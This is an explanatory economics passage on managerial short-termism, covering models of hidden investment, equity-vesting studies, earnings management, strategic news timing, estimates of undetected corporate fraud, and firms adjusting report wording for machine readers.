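*Stock-Based Compensation and CEO (Dis)Incentives* (Benmelech, Kandel and Veronesi, 2010) models mathematically how an executive might defend an unjustified share price. In the model, a company's opportunities grow quickly until, at some unpredictable time, growth slows. The chief executive can delay the slowdown by working harder, and owning shares gives them a reason to do so. But only the chief executive knows when growth has slowed. Investors see the company's dividends but not its investment, and they dismiss the chief executive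 if dividends stop following the path expected of a fast-growing company.

For example, a company with capital of 1,000 might earn 200 a year and spend 50 of it replacing worn-out equipment. While opportunities grow by 10% a year, it also spends 100 on expansion, which leaves 50 for dividends. If growth slows to 2%, expansion needs only 20 and the company should pay out 130. The discount rate is 10%, and investors expect the slowdown after ten years on average. If they learn of it at once, the model's formulas give a value of 2,125 just before the slowdown and 1,625 just after. The share price falls by nearly a quarter even though the dividend more than doubles.

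To hide the slowdown, the chief executive must raise the dividend by 10% a year from 50. This initially leaves 80 a year that the company can neither use well nor pay out, so the chief executive puts it into projects that lose money but preserve some of the cash. After thirteen years, the dividend would exceed what the company could pay even if it had invested properly throughout. The chief executive starts giving up good projects to fund it. Eventually the cash runs out, investors discover the truth, and the share price collapses.

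The company therefore invests too much at first and too little later, even though investors can never see its investment. This differs from Bebchuk and Stole's result for hidden investment because investors in the two models draw different conclusions from the figures they do see. In the customer-service example, investors welcome any extra profit. Here, a sudden rise in the dividend would reveal the slowdown, so the chief executive has a reason to get rid of the cash.

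Benmelech and colleagues propose paying chief executives partly in shares and partly through a bonus, such as generous severance pay, for revealing bad news about growth. The bonus makes up for the fall in their shares' value. A bonus alone would not work, because a chief executive could collect it sooner by letting the company slow down. With plausible numbers, the model implies that shares should make up no more than 40% of total pay at most companies, well below what large American companies now grant. That limit depends on the assumption that investors learn only from dividends. Real investors also read accounts and question managers, which should make a slowdown harder to hide.

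### A research cut that tells the truth

A cut in investment can also reveal good news. In the model by Aghamolla and colleagues, a sound company cuts research to show that a fall in its share price is temporary. The model can be used to calculate how much good investment is lost through such cuts.

The manager knows what the company will earn before investing, then decides how much to invest. Investors see only the earnings left after investment, which also vary for reasons outside the manager's control. An investment of k later returns √(2βk), where β (beta) is higher for a sounder company. If β is 100, the best investment is 50, which returns 100 for a net gain of 50.

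Suppose the manager gives equal weight to the current share price and the later one, and investors raise the current price by 1.25 for every extra 1 of reported earnings. The cash itself accounts for 1, and the other 0.25 reflects what the earnings suggest about the company's health. The manager will then stop investing once a further unit would return less than 1.25. The manager therefore invests 32, which returns 80, a net gain of 48. The company has cut its investment by more than a third and lost 2 of the 50 it could have gained.

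All companies in the model cut investment, even badly damaged ones, so investors never learn exactly how sound a company is. But sounder companies cut further below what they would otherwise choose, because they lose less from each additional cut. A company with high earnings before investment has less reason to cut, since its results already look strong.

The test comes from the mutual fund scandal of 2003, in which the 25 fund families involved lost an average of 14.1% of their assets within a year, by one estimate. Aghamolla and colleagues counted how often a company both cut research from the previous quarter and met analysts' forecasts or beat them by no more than one cent per share. Besides the rise of 16.4 percentage points already described, they found that this combination was 24.9 points more likely at companies in the upper half of those exposed.

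These effects are large for such small holdings. The funds owned an average of 0.1% of a company's shares, although this average counts every quarter before the scandal as zero. Such a holding was still about five times a normal day's trading, so selling it could plausibly have moved the price. Companies with more exposure did not use accounting adjustments more often to meet their forecasts, which is consistent with their relying on real cuts.

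Investors responded as if the cuts contained information. When more exposed companies met the forecast with the help of a research cut, their share returns over the three days around the announcement were 0.9% higher, beyond the usual response to better-than-expected earnings. Less exposed companies showed no such effect. If investors were merely correcting for a familiar trick, as in Stein's model, the cut should have had no additional effect at the more exposed companies either.

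The better returns lasted for all twelve quarters when the comparison was with companies that the scandal had also exposed. Compared with similar companies that missed forecasts in general, the advantage faded and was no longer statistically significant in the last two quarters. Both comparisons set companies that met their forecasts against companies that missed them, so part of the difference may reflect better business. The companies that made the cuts spent less on research relative to their size than the others for two quarters, but the gap then narrowed and eventually reversed.

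These results weaken a common test for short-termism. A company that narrowly meets its forecast after cutting research may be giving up long-run value to look better now, or it may be truthfully signalling that its troubles are temporary. Both cases look the same when the company reports its earnings. Weak returns later and lasting cuts would point to short-termism, while a recovery in both the share price and research spending would suggest that the troubles were temporary.

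## Do executives cut investment when they are about to sell shares?

A chief executive who sells shares in the same quarter as the company cuts research may have made the cut to get a better price. But the executive may instead have learned that demand is falling, which would be a good reason both to invest less and to sell. To show that a coming sale leads to cuts, researchers need to study executives who sell for reasons unrelated to the company's prospects.

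Comparing companies with different pay contracts does not show whether the contracts affect investment, because boards choose contracts to suit the business. Gopalan and colleagues found that executives' pay takes longer to vest at companies that do more research. Late vesting may encourage research, or boards may choose late vesting because research takes a long time to produce returns.

The total value of an executive's shares is also a poor guide, because a temporary rise in the price benefits only an executive who plans to sell soon. Earlier studies compared total holdings, and their results conflict. Three found that executives with more equity did more earnings management, which means choosing accounting treatments or business decisions to make reported profit hit a target. A fourth found no link between equity and accounting fraud. In *Equity Vesting and Investment*, the published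 version of their vesting study, Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2017) suggest that the results conflict because total holdings do not measure short-term incentives.

Recording executives' actual share sales would not help much, because some executives sell when they unexpectedly need cash. A sale they did not foresee cannot have influenced their earlier investment decisions.

### What finance chiefs say they would do

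For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives, most of them chief financial officers, and interviewed another 20. About two thirds of the survey answers came from an e-mail survey of 3,174 members of a professional organisation, and the rest from a conference in New York in November 2003. Most of the analysis covers the 312 companies the researchers could identify as publicly traded.

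Eighty percent of the executives said they would reduce discretionary spending to meet an earnings target, and 55% said they would delay a new project even if this sacrificed a little value. The spending question combined research with advertising and maintenance, so the 80% figure does not show how many would cut research in particular. Separately, 78% said they would give up at least a little value to report smoother earnings.

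The survey also described a project that offers a 16% return at a company that needs 12% for the same risk, so the project is worth doing. But it would lower this quarter's earnings by 10 cents per share, and analysts expect $1.90. When the company could take the project and still earn $1.90, the executives put the probability of going ahead at 80% on average. When taking it would lower earnings from $1.90 to $1.80, the average fell to 59%. This 21-point drop is more informative than either figure alone, because any other reason to reject a 16% return would apply equally in both cases.

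The average was lower still, about 52%, when earnings would be $1.40 without the project and $1.30 with it, so that the company would miss the forecast either way. Managers who cared only about reaching the forecast would have no reason to refuse the project in that case. The result surprised Graham and colleagues, but it fits Stein's model, in which there is no target to reach and investors extrapolate from every dollar of earnings.

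The executives' reasons also fit the theories. More than 80% agreed that meeting targets helps to maintain or raise the share price, as in Stein's model, and over three quarters agreed that managers care about their own reputation, as in Narayanan's. They disagreed about whether bonuses mattered. Some interviewees explained that investors expect any healthy company to be able to find an extra cent or two of earnings, so a company that falls short appears to have hidden problems. A manager in Stein's model who stops borrowing from next year's profit faces the same difficulty.

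Only about one in ten of the executives approached took part in the survey, and their companies were larger and more profitable than most. Graham and colleagues think the true figures may be higher, since people do not like to admit to destroying value. But they also acknowledge that executives may repeat what they learned in business school, and that beliefs do not always match actions. The questions were about earnings targets, not the executives' own plans to sell shares. The survey therefore makes short-termism plausible, but it does not show that an upcoming share sale causes it.

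### Shares that vest on a schedule

Edmans and colleagues study share sales prompted by vesting dates that the board set years earlier. Shares granted in May 2006, for example, may vest in May 2009, whatever the company's prospects are by then. The executive knows the date in advance and can plan for it. Many executives have too much of their wealth in one company, so they sell some shares when vesting allows it. Some also sell to pay the tax due at vesting.

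Since 2006, American regulators have required companies to disclose each equity award separately, which allows researchers to estimate how much equity vests in each quarter. Edmans and colleagues calculate that James McCann, chief executive of the florist 1-800-Flowers.com, had about $301,000 of equity vesting in the second quarter of the financial year ending in June 2009, $70,000 in the fourth, and none in the other two. These figures count each option as a fraction of a share, depending on how closely its value follows the share price. Edmans and colleagues then test whether investment at the same company grows more slowly in quarters when more equity vests.

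Some of the vesting dates are estimates. The records show how many of McCann's shares vested during the year but not when, so the study divides them equally between the two dates on which he later received awards. Options are easier to date because they expire on an anniversary of the grant. When the study considers options separately, the results hold for most measures of investment.

The sample covers 2,043 American companies between 2007 and 2010, excluding financial companies and utilities. On average, $785,000 of a chief executive's equity vested in a quarter, although none vested in 62% of quarters. When vesting equity was one standard deviation higher, or about $2.3 million, the growth of research and net capital spending was lower by an annualised 0.2% of the company's assets. This is 11% of what the average company invests. For a company with the median assets of $856 million, it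 is $1.8 million a year, or about $450,000 for the quarter. Investment may still have risen from the previous quarter, but by less than it otherwise would have.

The same increase in vesting equity was associated with $140,000 of extra share sales in that quarter, 16% of the average but only about 6 cents for every extra dollar that vested. The median chief executive already held $13 million of vested equity and could, in principle, have sold some of it at any time. But Edmans and colleagues explain that many companies require executives to keep a minimum holding, and that some executives want to keep their votes or show confidence in the company. When more shares vest, they can sell some and still hold enough for these purposes.

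If vesting affected investment only through the extra share sales it prompted, the median company would have held back roughly $3 of investment for every extra dollar of shares its chief executive sold. Either executives react strongly to small sales, or they plan to sell more than they eventually do, or vesting also affects investment in some other way. Actual sales, regardless of vesting, had almost no relation to investment growth. Edmans and colleagues attribute this to unplanned sales, which obscure the effect of planned ones.

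Companies report a quarter's earnings only after the quarter ends. If an executive sells shares during the quarter, a cut in investment can therefore raise the sale price only if investors hear about the higher earnings before the sale. In quarters with more vesting equity, analysts raised their earnings forecasts, and companies issued more positive guidance, meaning public statements about the earnings to expect. When the companies later reported, they were more likely to beat analysts' forecasts by no more than one cent per share. One standard deviation more vesting equity raised that likelihood, which averaged 11.1%, by 4 percentage points.

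Positive guidance raised the share price by 2.5% on average. Chief executives sold an average of $958,000 of shares in the next twenty trading days, so they gained about $24,000. This is little compared with their pay, but cutting investment may cost them even less. Suppose a company drops projects that would have cost $450,000 and been worth $495,000. The owners lose $45,000. A chief executive who owns 2% of the company, which is close to what the sample's median figures imply, bears $900 of that loss.

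### Other explanations for the slower growth

Boards might schedule vesting for quarters in which they expect fewer good projects, but they would have to predict the company's opportunities several years ahead, quarter by quarter. Edmans and colleagues still found slower growth in investment when they counted only equity granted at least two years earlier. Cutting investment could also help a company meet a performance target that triggers vesting, so they excluded awards tied to such targets. The conclusion did not change.

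It is harder to show that the slower growth did harm. If executives normally spend too much, caring more about the share price may lead them to drop wasteful projects. But a general drive for efficiency should reduce other costs too, and the study found no change in operating expenses relative to sales. Investment also partly recovered over the next three quarters, though not on every measure, and executives would have little reason to restart projects they had dropped as wasteful.

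At companies with below-median ownership by institutions such as pension funds, the estimated effect was about six times as large as at the rest, where it was too small to distinguish from zero. Large investors have more reason to study a company's long-run value, so cutting investment to raise current earnings should impress them less. The effect was also generally weaker for younger chief executives, who have more of their careers ahead of them and so more to lose if the cuts do lasting damage.

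Edmans and colleagues accept that none of this evidence conclusively rules out efficient cuts. Share returns over the following years are a more direct test. A sound company that cut research to send a truthful signal would also recover, but it is not obvious why it would need to send that signal just as shares vest.

Seasonal habits could also produce this pattern. Companies tend to grant equity in the same months each year, so it also tends to vest in the same months, and their spending may follow a yearly pattern too. The study allows for seasonal patterns that companies share, but a single company may have its own. If its spending usually dips in the quarter when equity vests and then recovers, the data will show the same pattern even if vesting doesn't affect spending. The amount that vests varies from year to year, which only partly separates the two explanations.

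The results are also weaker for the level of investment than for its growth. All five measures of investment were lower when more equity vested, but only one difference was significant at the 5% level. Edmans and colleagues suggest that companies find it easier to postpone new hiring and new programmes than to cut existing ones. This is plausible, but the main result still depends on how the study measures investment.

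### An accounting rule that ended the wait

A single event that affects similar companies in different years is less likely to reflect yearly habits. *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment* (Ladika and Sautner, 2020) uses FAS 123-R, a 2004 American accounting rule that made companies deduct the cost of paying people in options from their reported profit. The rule also applied to options granted earlier that had not yet vested, but a company could avoid this charge by letting them vest before the rule took effect. In the study, 723 companies did so, which reduced their chief executives' incentives from unvested equity by 78%.

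The rule applied from each company's first financial year that began after 15 June 2005, so a company whose year ended in June had to comply from July 2005, while one whose year ended in May had until June 2006. The companies were otherwise very similar, so the rule divided them almost at random into an earlier and a later group. If early vesting leads to cuts, the first group should be more likely to cut investment in 2005 and the second in 2006.

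Ladika and Sautner found that early vesting led chief executives to cut research and capital spending by a total of $14 million at the median company. The cuts were larger where the executive's incentives had become more short-term. Soon afterwards, the companies reported higher earnings and beat analysts' forecasts more often, and their share prices rose for a time. Over the next year, the chief executives exercised 65% more options and sold most of the resulting shares.

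The $14 million cut is much larger than the $1.8 million a year that Edmans and colleagues estimate, but the two studies measure different changes. The smaller figure is for a quarter in which an unusually large amount of equity vested. Chief executives in that sample still held an average of $5.7 million in unvested equity, which gave them a reason to protect the later share price. The accounting rule led companies to remove most of this incentive at once.

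Companies chose whether to let options vest early, and a board that did so to protect reported profit might also have favoured cutting investment. The different deadlines help with this problem because companies in both groups made the same choice in different years, but they do not help if the rule itself affected investment on those dates. Cronqvist, Ladika and Sautner (2018), in *Limited Attention to Detail in Financial Markets*, found that companies reported much slower earnings growth when they began deducting option costs. Analysts and investors lowered their valuations, even though underlying profitability had not changed.

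Managers who expected this reaction might have cut investment to soften it, whether or not they planned to sell shares. The cuts were larger where incentives had become more short-term, which suggests that vesting mattered. But the companies with the most unvested options probably also had the highest option costs to report.

*The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2015) reports that early vesting also let chief executives take an extra $1.5 million of equity with them when they left, and that the rate of voluntary departures rose from 6% to 19%. The typical departing chief executive was in their mid-fifties, according to Ladika and Sautner, and many moved to other work, for example in private equity. Some of the fall in investment may therefore have come from changes of leadership. However, a chief executive who cuts investment before leaving and selling is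 also behaving as the theory of short-termism predicts.

The rule might also have reduced investment by making options a smaller part of pay. Carline, Pryshchepa and Wang studied companies whose chief executives lost option incentives because of it. These companies moved into safer lines of business and their total risk fell by 8%, but their investment did not change significantly. This makes it less likely that smaller option awards explain the cuts Ladika and Sautner found.

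### Spending that investors can see

Both vesting studies measure research and capital spending, which companies report in their accounts. Neither Stein nor Bebchuk and Stole would expect managers to cut spending that investors can see, yet both studies found lower spending.

Timing may explain part of this, because a quarter's spending appears in the accounts only after the quarter has ended. An executive who raises investors' expectations and sells before the accounts come out can profit from a cut that investors have not yet seen. This explanation fits the executives in Ladika and Sautner's study less well, because they sold over the following year.

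Investors who can see how much a company invests may also misjudge what that investment is worth. Research spending lowers reported profit immediately, but its returns come much later and are hard to predict. Edmans and colleagues cite evidence that the market undervalues research, which would give executives a reason to cut it even when investors can see the cut. Capital spending affects profit more slowly, through depreciation and interest.

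The effect of options may therefore depend on how managers expect the market to react, as Souder and Bromiley (2017) argue in *Timing for Dollars*. A manager might expect investors to welcome research immediately but take longer to appreciate a new factory. When free to exercise options, this manager should spend more on research and less on factories. The two vesting studies, however, found that research and capital spending were both lower.

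Hidden investment is harder for researchers to measure, for much the same reason that investors overlook it. Graham and colleagues interviewed finance chiefs, who said that companies can meet their targets by postponing hiring, maintenance and software spending.

If executives made many such cuts when their shares vested, operating expenses should have fallen relative to sales. Edmans and colleagues found no change, but a cut of a few hundred thousand dollars would be hard to detect among the expenses of a company with $856 million in assets. The estimates of $1.8 million and $14 million therefore leave out most of the investment that, according to Stein's theory, should be cut most.

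## How do managers raise the price without raising the firm's value?

Cutting research raises this year's profit, but the company loses whatever the research would have earned. Managers who want a higher share price often have cheaper options. They can use the room for judgement in accounting rules, offer customers discounts to buy early, or hold back good news until they are ready to sell shares, and some go further and lie.

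### Moving profit between years

A company that delivers goods in December and receives the money in March counts the sale in December's profit. It must also estimate how much its customers will never pay. Accountants use the term "accruals" for such differences between profit and cash flow. Accruals usually make profit a better guide to the year's business than cash flow alone, but they depend on managers' estimates.

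Suppose a company normally has sales of 100, expenses of 60 and a profit of 40. This year sales dip to 90, so it should report a profit of 30. Its expenses include 12 for customers' debts that it expects to go unpaid, but the manager enters only 2, so reported expenses fall to 50 and reported profit rises to 40. Next year customers default on the full 12. The company has set aside only 2, so it must charge the other 10 to that year's profit, which falls from 40 to 30. The manager has moved 10 of profit from next year into this one without changing the company's cash in either year.

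Because of this reversal, the manager must understate bad debts by another 10 next year just to replace the profit already used and report 40 again. To report 45, the manager must understate them by 15.

Gerakos, Rabe and Resutek (2025), in *Distinguishing accruals-based from real-based earnings management*, use the same sales and profit figures to compare an accounting entry with a real cut. In their example, cutting advertising by 10 costs the company 15 of sales a year later:

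| | Profit in the bad year | Profit a year later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Bad debts understated by 10 | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Advertising cut by 10 | 40 | 25 | 65 |

The accounting entry costs the owners less, but it may be riskier for the manager. *Earnings management through real activities manipulation* (Roychowdhury, 2006) points out that auditors and regulators are more likely to question an accounting estimate than a decision about prices or production. Accounting choices can also cover only a limited shortfall. A manager who relies on them and finds in January that the shortfall is too large can no longer increase December's sales.

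Stricter accounting rules can therefore push managers towards the more wasteful method. After America tightened its rules with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, companies shifted from managing accruals to changing investment and other spending, according to a study by Cohen, Dey and Lys that Edmans and colleagues cite.

### Early discounts and full warehouses

A company can bring sales forward by offering a discount or cheap credit in the last weeks of its financial year. Carmakers often offer interest-free loans then. That year's profit rises as long as the discounted price covers the cost of the goods. But some of these customers would have paid the full price the following year, and others learn to wait for the next discount.

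Overproduction raises reported profit because accountants spread fixed costs over all the units made, including those not yet sold. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of 1,000 a year, spends 5 on materials for each unit, and can sell 100 units a year at 20 each. If it makes 100 units, each is assigned 10 of the fixed costs and so costs 15. The profit is 5 per unit, or 500. If the factory makes 200 units, each is assigned only 5 of the fixed costs, and the profit on the 100 units it sells doubles to 1,000. The other half of the fixed costs is recorded as part of the value of the unsold stock.

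The extra units, however, eliminate the factory's cash surplus. It receives 2,000 from customers in either case, but making the extra units raises its spending from 1,500 to 2,000. If it makes nothing the following year and sells the stock, it still has to pay its fixed costs, and its profit is zero even before storage costs.

These methods leave traces in published accounts. Discounts and overproduction raise production costs relative to sales and tend to lower cash flow. Cuts in advertising, training or research lower spending and raise cash flow. Roychowdhury looked for these traces at companies that had barely avoided a loss.

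### The shortage of small losses

If companies never adjusted their profits, we might expect about as many to report a tiny loss as a tiny profit. In 1997 Burgstahler and Dichev found a sharp jump at zero, with fewer small losses and more small profits than expected. A similar jump appears where profits just meet analysts' forecasts. The obvious explanation is that managers who would have fallen just short of zero or the forecast found a way to reach it.

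Roychowdhury found the jump at zero in 21,758 annual results of American companies from 1987 to 2001, and studied the 503 cases in which profit was between zero and 0.5% of assets. For each industry and year, Roychowdhury estimated the cash flow, production costs and discretionary spending that would be normal for a company with given sales and growth. The barely profitable companies differed from others in these ways, as a percentage of assets:

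| | Compared with all other companies | Compared with those whose profit or loss was within 7.5% of assets |
|---|---|---|
| Cash flow from operations | −2.0 | −1.7 |
| Discretionary spending | −5.9 | −1.8 |
| Production costs | +5.0 | +2.8 |

Weak demand could also force a company to cut its prices and leave it with unsold stock. But companies that reported losses presumably faced worse conditions, and their production costs were less unusual. The excess in production costs was also larger in manufacturing, where companies can overproduce. These comparisons favour earnings management over weak demand as the explanation, at least for production costs. The evidence on discretionary spending is weaker, because the gap shrinks by more than two thirds when the companies are compared with others of similar profitability.

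The jump may have other causes. Beaver and colleagues argue that taxes contribute to it, because they pull profits towards zero more than they pull losses. Durtschi and Easton blame the common practice of dividing profit by the company's market value. Investors value loss-making companies differently, so this division can make small losses look rarer. Roychowdhury avoids that problem by dividing by assets, and finds similar results when selecting companies by profit before tax. However, Dechow, Richardson and Tuna looked for unusual accruals at companies with small profits but found none.

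The accounting scholar Ray Ball has criticized this whole line of research. Gerakos and colleagues report his view that the belief in widespread earnings management is among the most incorrect in the accounting literature. He considers the implied amounts of earnings management implausibly large. He also asks how academics could detect from published accounts what auditors apparently miss, even though auditors have much better information and good reason to look.

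Gerakos and colleagues respond by testing whether the suspicious profits reverse. They compared 3,268 annual results in which profit rose slightly without growth in sales with 19,597 in which both rose. In the suspicious cases, about 14 cents less of each extra dollar of profit lasted into the next year. The difference appeared in both cash flow and accruals, as expected if companies used both real actions and accounting to raise profit.

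They also studied fourth-quarter results, comparing companies that met analysts' forecasts or beat them by one cent per share with companies that missed by one or two cents. In this comparison, the reversal came only through accruals. This is plausible, because a manager who expects to miss a forecast by a cent has only a few weeks to change the business but can still revise an estimate. The result fits less well with what finance chiefs told Graham and colleagues. The chiefs were more willing to admit to real actions than to accounting ones, perhaps because real actions are more respectable.

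Earnings management must eventually reverse, but a reversal does not prove that managers managed earnings. Profit that rises while sales stagnate may come from temporary luck, such as cheap raw materials, and will then fade whatever the manager does. There is evidence of some earnings management around targets, but the size of the jump is a poor measure of its extent.

### Does equity pay increase it?

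Studies of executives' total holdings conflict. Bergstresser and Philippon found in 2006 that accruals were larger where the chief executive's pay depended more on the share price, while Erickson, Hanlon and Maydew found no link between executives' equity incentives and accounting fraud. Both could be right, since equity might lead managers to estimate bad debts optimistically, which is usually legal, without leading them to commit fraud.

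Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker (2010) later compared chief executives with different equity incentives at otherwise similar companies. They found no sign that more equity led to more accounting irregularities, and some evidence that it led to fewer. The link Bergstresser and Philippon found may therefore reflect differences between companies rather than an effect of pay.

Equity that executives can already sell may matter more than their total holdings. Edmans and colleagues mention a study that linked vested shares to corporate fraud, and two that linked large holdings of vested options to misreporting. But executives decide how long to keep vested equity, and that decision may depend on what they know about the accounts, so scheduled vesting dates provide a better test.

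### Good news in the month of the sale

*Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months* (Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and colleagues, 2018) uses those dates to study when companies publish news. A chief executive can often choose when to announce a new product or client, but has little control over the date of an earnings report. If executives time news for their own benefit, only the news whose date they can choose should become more frequent when their equity vests.

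In a sample of 337,547 news releases, companies released 0.57 more discretionary news items, or 20% of the monthly average, in months when chief executives could expect to sell equity because it was scheduled to vest. News with a fixed date did not increase. The extra items were positive in tone, and companies released less discretionary news in the months just before and after. Executives therefore seem to have moved good news into the vesting month rather than produced more of it.

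One such news item raised the share price by 0.40% relative to the market over 16 days, but by only 0.25% over 31 days. Edmans and colleagues attribute the temporary part of the rise to news drawing potential buyers' attention to the company. The extra buyers also make it easier to sell a large holding without pushing the price down. When news came within 30 days of a vesting date, the median chief executive first sold shares five days after the news.

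Chief executives gain little from moving an announcement to raise the share price. They had an average of $5.26 million of equity vesting each year, so a price 0.40% higher would bring them about $21,000. But moving an announcement takes little effort and, according to Edmans and colleagues, is legal. It also doesn't change the company's projects, so we expect executives to do it more readily than they would cut investment.

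Executives about to receive options have the opposite incentive, because a lower share price on the grant date usually lets them buy shares at a lower price. Daines, McQueen and Schonlau found that companies tended to issue negative earnings guidance before scheduled option grants and positive guidance afterwards.

### Selective truth and fraud

Releasing information selectively can do harm even when every statement is true. Suppose a chief executive announces a real contract in the month of a share sale. If the executive brought the announcement forward, investors, employees and suppliers learned something useful sooner. If the executive held it back for three weeks, anyone who sold shares in the meantime probably received too little for them.

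Under American law, selective disclosure can be securities fraud, which includes untrue statements about important facts and omissions that make other statements misleading. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, give the example of the auction house Sotheby's, which had fixed prices with its rival Christie's. Shareholders sued because Sotheby's had not disclosed that much of its revenue depended on this arrangement. Its accounts broke no accounting rule, but investors who relied on them would have expected the revenue to last.

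Recent American cases over claims about AI involve both omissions and false statements. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American securities regulator, settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. The regulator found that Presto did not disclose that another company owned the speech technology in the first version it sold. It also found that Presto later claimed its system removed the need for people to take orders, although people still had to help with the vast majority of them. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings and paid no fine.

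In April 2025 federal prosecutors brought fraud charges against the founder of Nate, a private company with a shopping app. He had raised more than $42 million from investors. The prosecutors alleged that he told investors AI completed customers' purchases, when workers abroad were completing them by hand. An outsider who used the app would have seen an order go through and could not easily have told whether AI or a person had processed it.

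### How much fraud goes undetected?

Regulatory and court cases include only the frauds that somebody detected. To estimate the rest, Dyck and colleagues use the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron and about a fifth of all large listed American companies. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's clients had to find new auditors. Investors who bet on falling share prices, as well as journalists, also had reason to examine these clients closely.

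The calculation assumes that Andersen's clients had been no more fraudulent than other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among them. The chance of detection in normal times is then

share of other companies with an exposed fraud ÷ share of Andersen's clients with an exposed fraud

For example, if frauds were detected at 1% of other companies and 3% of Andersen's clients, a fraud at one of the other companies would have a one in three chance of being detected. Dyck and colleagues count only frauds that began before the end of November 2001, so the companies could not have changed their behaviour in response to the scrutiny.

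Their best estimate is about one third, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. They combine this with the number of known cases and conclude that 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with an interval from 7% to 14%. They also estimate that 41% misreport their accounts, not counting clerical errors. This figure includes misapplied accounting rules even without proof of intent.

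The fraud estimate could be too low, because the new scrutiny surely missed some fraud. It would be too high if Andersen's clients had been worse than other companies from the start, but Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign of this. They call the frauds "alleged" because the companies settled the lawsuits before any court ruled on intent.

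The result also depends on the type of fraud used to estimate detection. The one-third figure averages the estimates for frauds that auditors exposed and for corrected accounts. For securities fraud of all kinds, the same method gives a detection rate of 47%, which would imply that about 7% of companies commit it each year. Dyck and colleagues prefer the lower rate because new auditors had little chance of uncovering misconduct such as price-fixing. An earlier draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), estimated that a quarter of frauds were detected and that one company in seven was committing fraud. All these figures cover a period that included the late-1990s boom, and they do not show how much of the fraud was due to executives' pay.

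### Writing for machines

Many investors now use software to read company reports. Automated downloads of American companies' annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, according to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Some of this software measures a report's tone by counting negative words, and a company that knows which words it counts can avoid them.

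*How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) tests whether companies write for machines. Researchers had long used a list of negative words from a Harvard dictionary designed for psychology. The list includes words such as "tax" and "liability", which are routine in a financial report. In 2011 Loughran and McDonald published a list made for finance, and investors soon began using it in their software. If companies write for machines, those with many machine readers should have started avoiding the words on the new list only after 2011.

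Cao and colleagues found that until 2010, the difference between the two word counts followed the same trend at companies with many automated downloads and at those with few. After that, companies with many downloads cut their use of words on the finance list relative to the others, but there was no similar change for the Harvard list. A general improvement in business, or a general shift to more cheerful writing, should have reduced the use of words on both lists.

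The same pattern appeared when the technology changed. In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that judges words in context rather than counting them. Negative tone as measured by BERT then fell more at companies whose shareholders were better able to use AI. Managers at companies with more machine readers also sounded more positive and excited on conference calls, according to voice-analysis software. In 2020 Luke Ellis, then chief executive of the investment firm Man Group, said he had been coached to avoid words and phrases that algorithms might pick up.

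Some of these changes help investors. Cao and colleagues also found that companies with more machine readers published reports that software could process more easily, which lets information reach the market sooner. But replacing a word because an algorithm scores it as negative improves the report's score without adding any information about the business. Someone who reads the whole report may not be deceived, because the bad news may still be there in other words.

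Companies adjusted their tone more when they needed to raise outside money, and less when they faced a higher risk of lawsuits. The incentive therefore resembles the one behind earnings management, and the law limits the practice to some extent. Investors can learn to discount a cheerful report, but then, as in Stein's model, a company that writes plainly may look worse than it is.

Software developers can respond by designing algorithms on the assumption that companies will adapt. But a new algorithm has to learn from old reports, whose authors had other readers in mind.

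## How much long-run value is lost, and how much do investors see through?

Managers can neglect the future even when investors value distant cash correctly, as Stein's model shows. Investors can also undervalue distant cash without much harm to the economy, if other companies take up the projects that listed ones neglect. Critics and defenders of the stock market often use evidence on one of these points to settle another. The vesting studies suggest that some managers respond to the current price, but they do not show whether investors undervalue distant cash or whether the total loss is large.

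### Does the price look far ahead?

According to Stein, a 1985 study by McConnell and Muscarella found that share prices rose when companies announced higher investment, except in the oil industry. If investors looked only at this year's profit, prices would have fallen, because spending comes before returns. Jensen concluded that investors are not short-sighted, and that managers who want a high share price therefore have no reason to hold investment back.

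Stein objects to the conclusion about managers. Short-sighted managers demand a higher return before they approve a project, so the projects they announce are unusually good. Suppose projects cost 100 and pay off a year later, with returns spread evenly between 0% and 40%, and investors demand 10%. A manager who serves the owners approves every project that returns more than 10%. The average approved project returns 25% and adds 13.6 to the company's value. A manager who demands 23.5%, like the one in the earlier example who is about to sell 2% of their shares, approves projects that return about 32% and add 19.8 on average, but turns down 45% of the worthwhile projects. The share price rises more on each announcement because the manager is more short-sighted.

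One difficulty with this reply is that, in Stein's model, managers have no reason to demand a 23.5% return on spending that investors can see, which includes announced projects. But if managers are short-sighted only about hidden investment, price reactions to announcements cannot be used to measure the problem, because companies do not announce hidden investment.

The price reactions are also a weak test of whether investors are short-sighted. If investors wrongly demanded a 15% return instead of 10%, they would still value the short-sighted manager's average project at 14.6 more than it cost. A price rise therefore rules out only extreme short-sightedness among investors.

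Young companies provide more direct evidence, because investors often buy their shares before they make any profit. The Chicago economist Steven Kaplan (2017) notes in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* that only 4% of the more than 180 biotechnology companies that went public between 2013 and 2016 were profitable. Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, gives older examples in an extract from his book *Missing the Target* in Business Law Today. Amazon had no earnings when it went public, but investors valued it at half a billion dollars. Apple, Google and Facebook went public at about 100 times their earnings, more than five times the overall market's ratio.

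Roe also points to the Covid-19 pandemic. By June 2020, analysts estimated that second-quarter earnings would be more than 40% below those of a year earlier, yet the stock market ended the year at a record high. This is roughly what the present-value formula implies for a short crisis. In the earlier example of a share worth 100, whose payments start at 5 and grow by 3% a year, losing 40% of the first payment lowers the value by less than 2. Roe acknowledges that low interest rates also supported prices in 2020, so the record high does not reflect investors' patience alone.

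Stein's answer on start-ups, that current earnings are a poor guide to their future, applies to most of these examples. A money manager told him that analysts of young technology companies joke, "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." The pandemic is a similar case, because everyone knew why earnings had fallen and had reason to think the cause would pass. But investors may reasonably take an unexplained shortfall at a mature company as bad news about later years.

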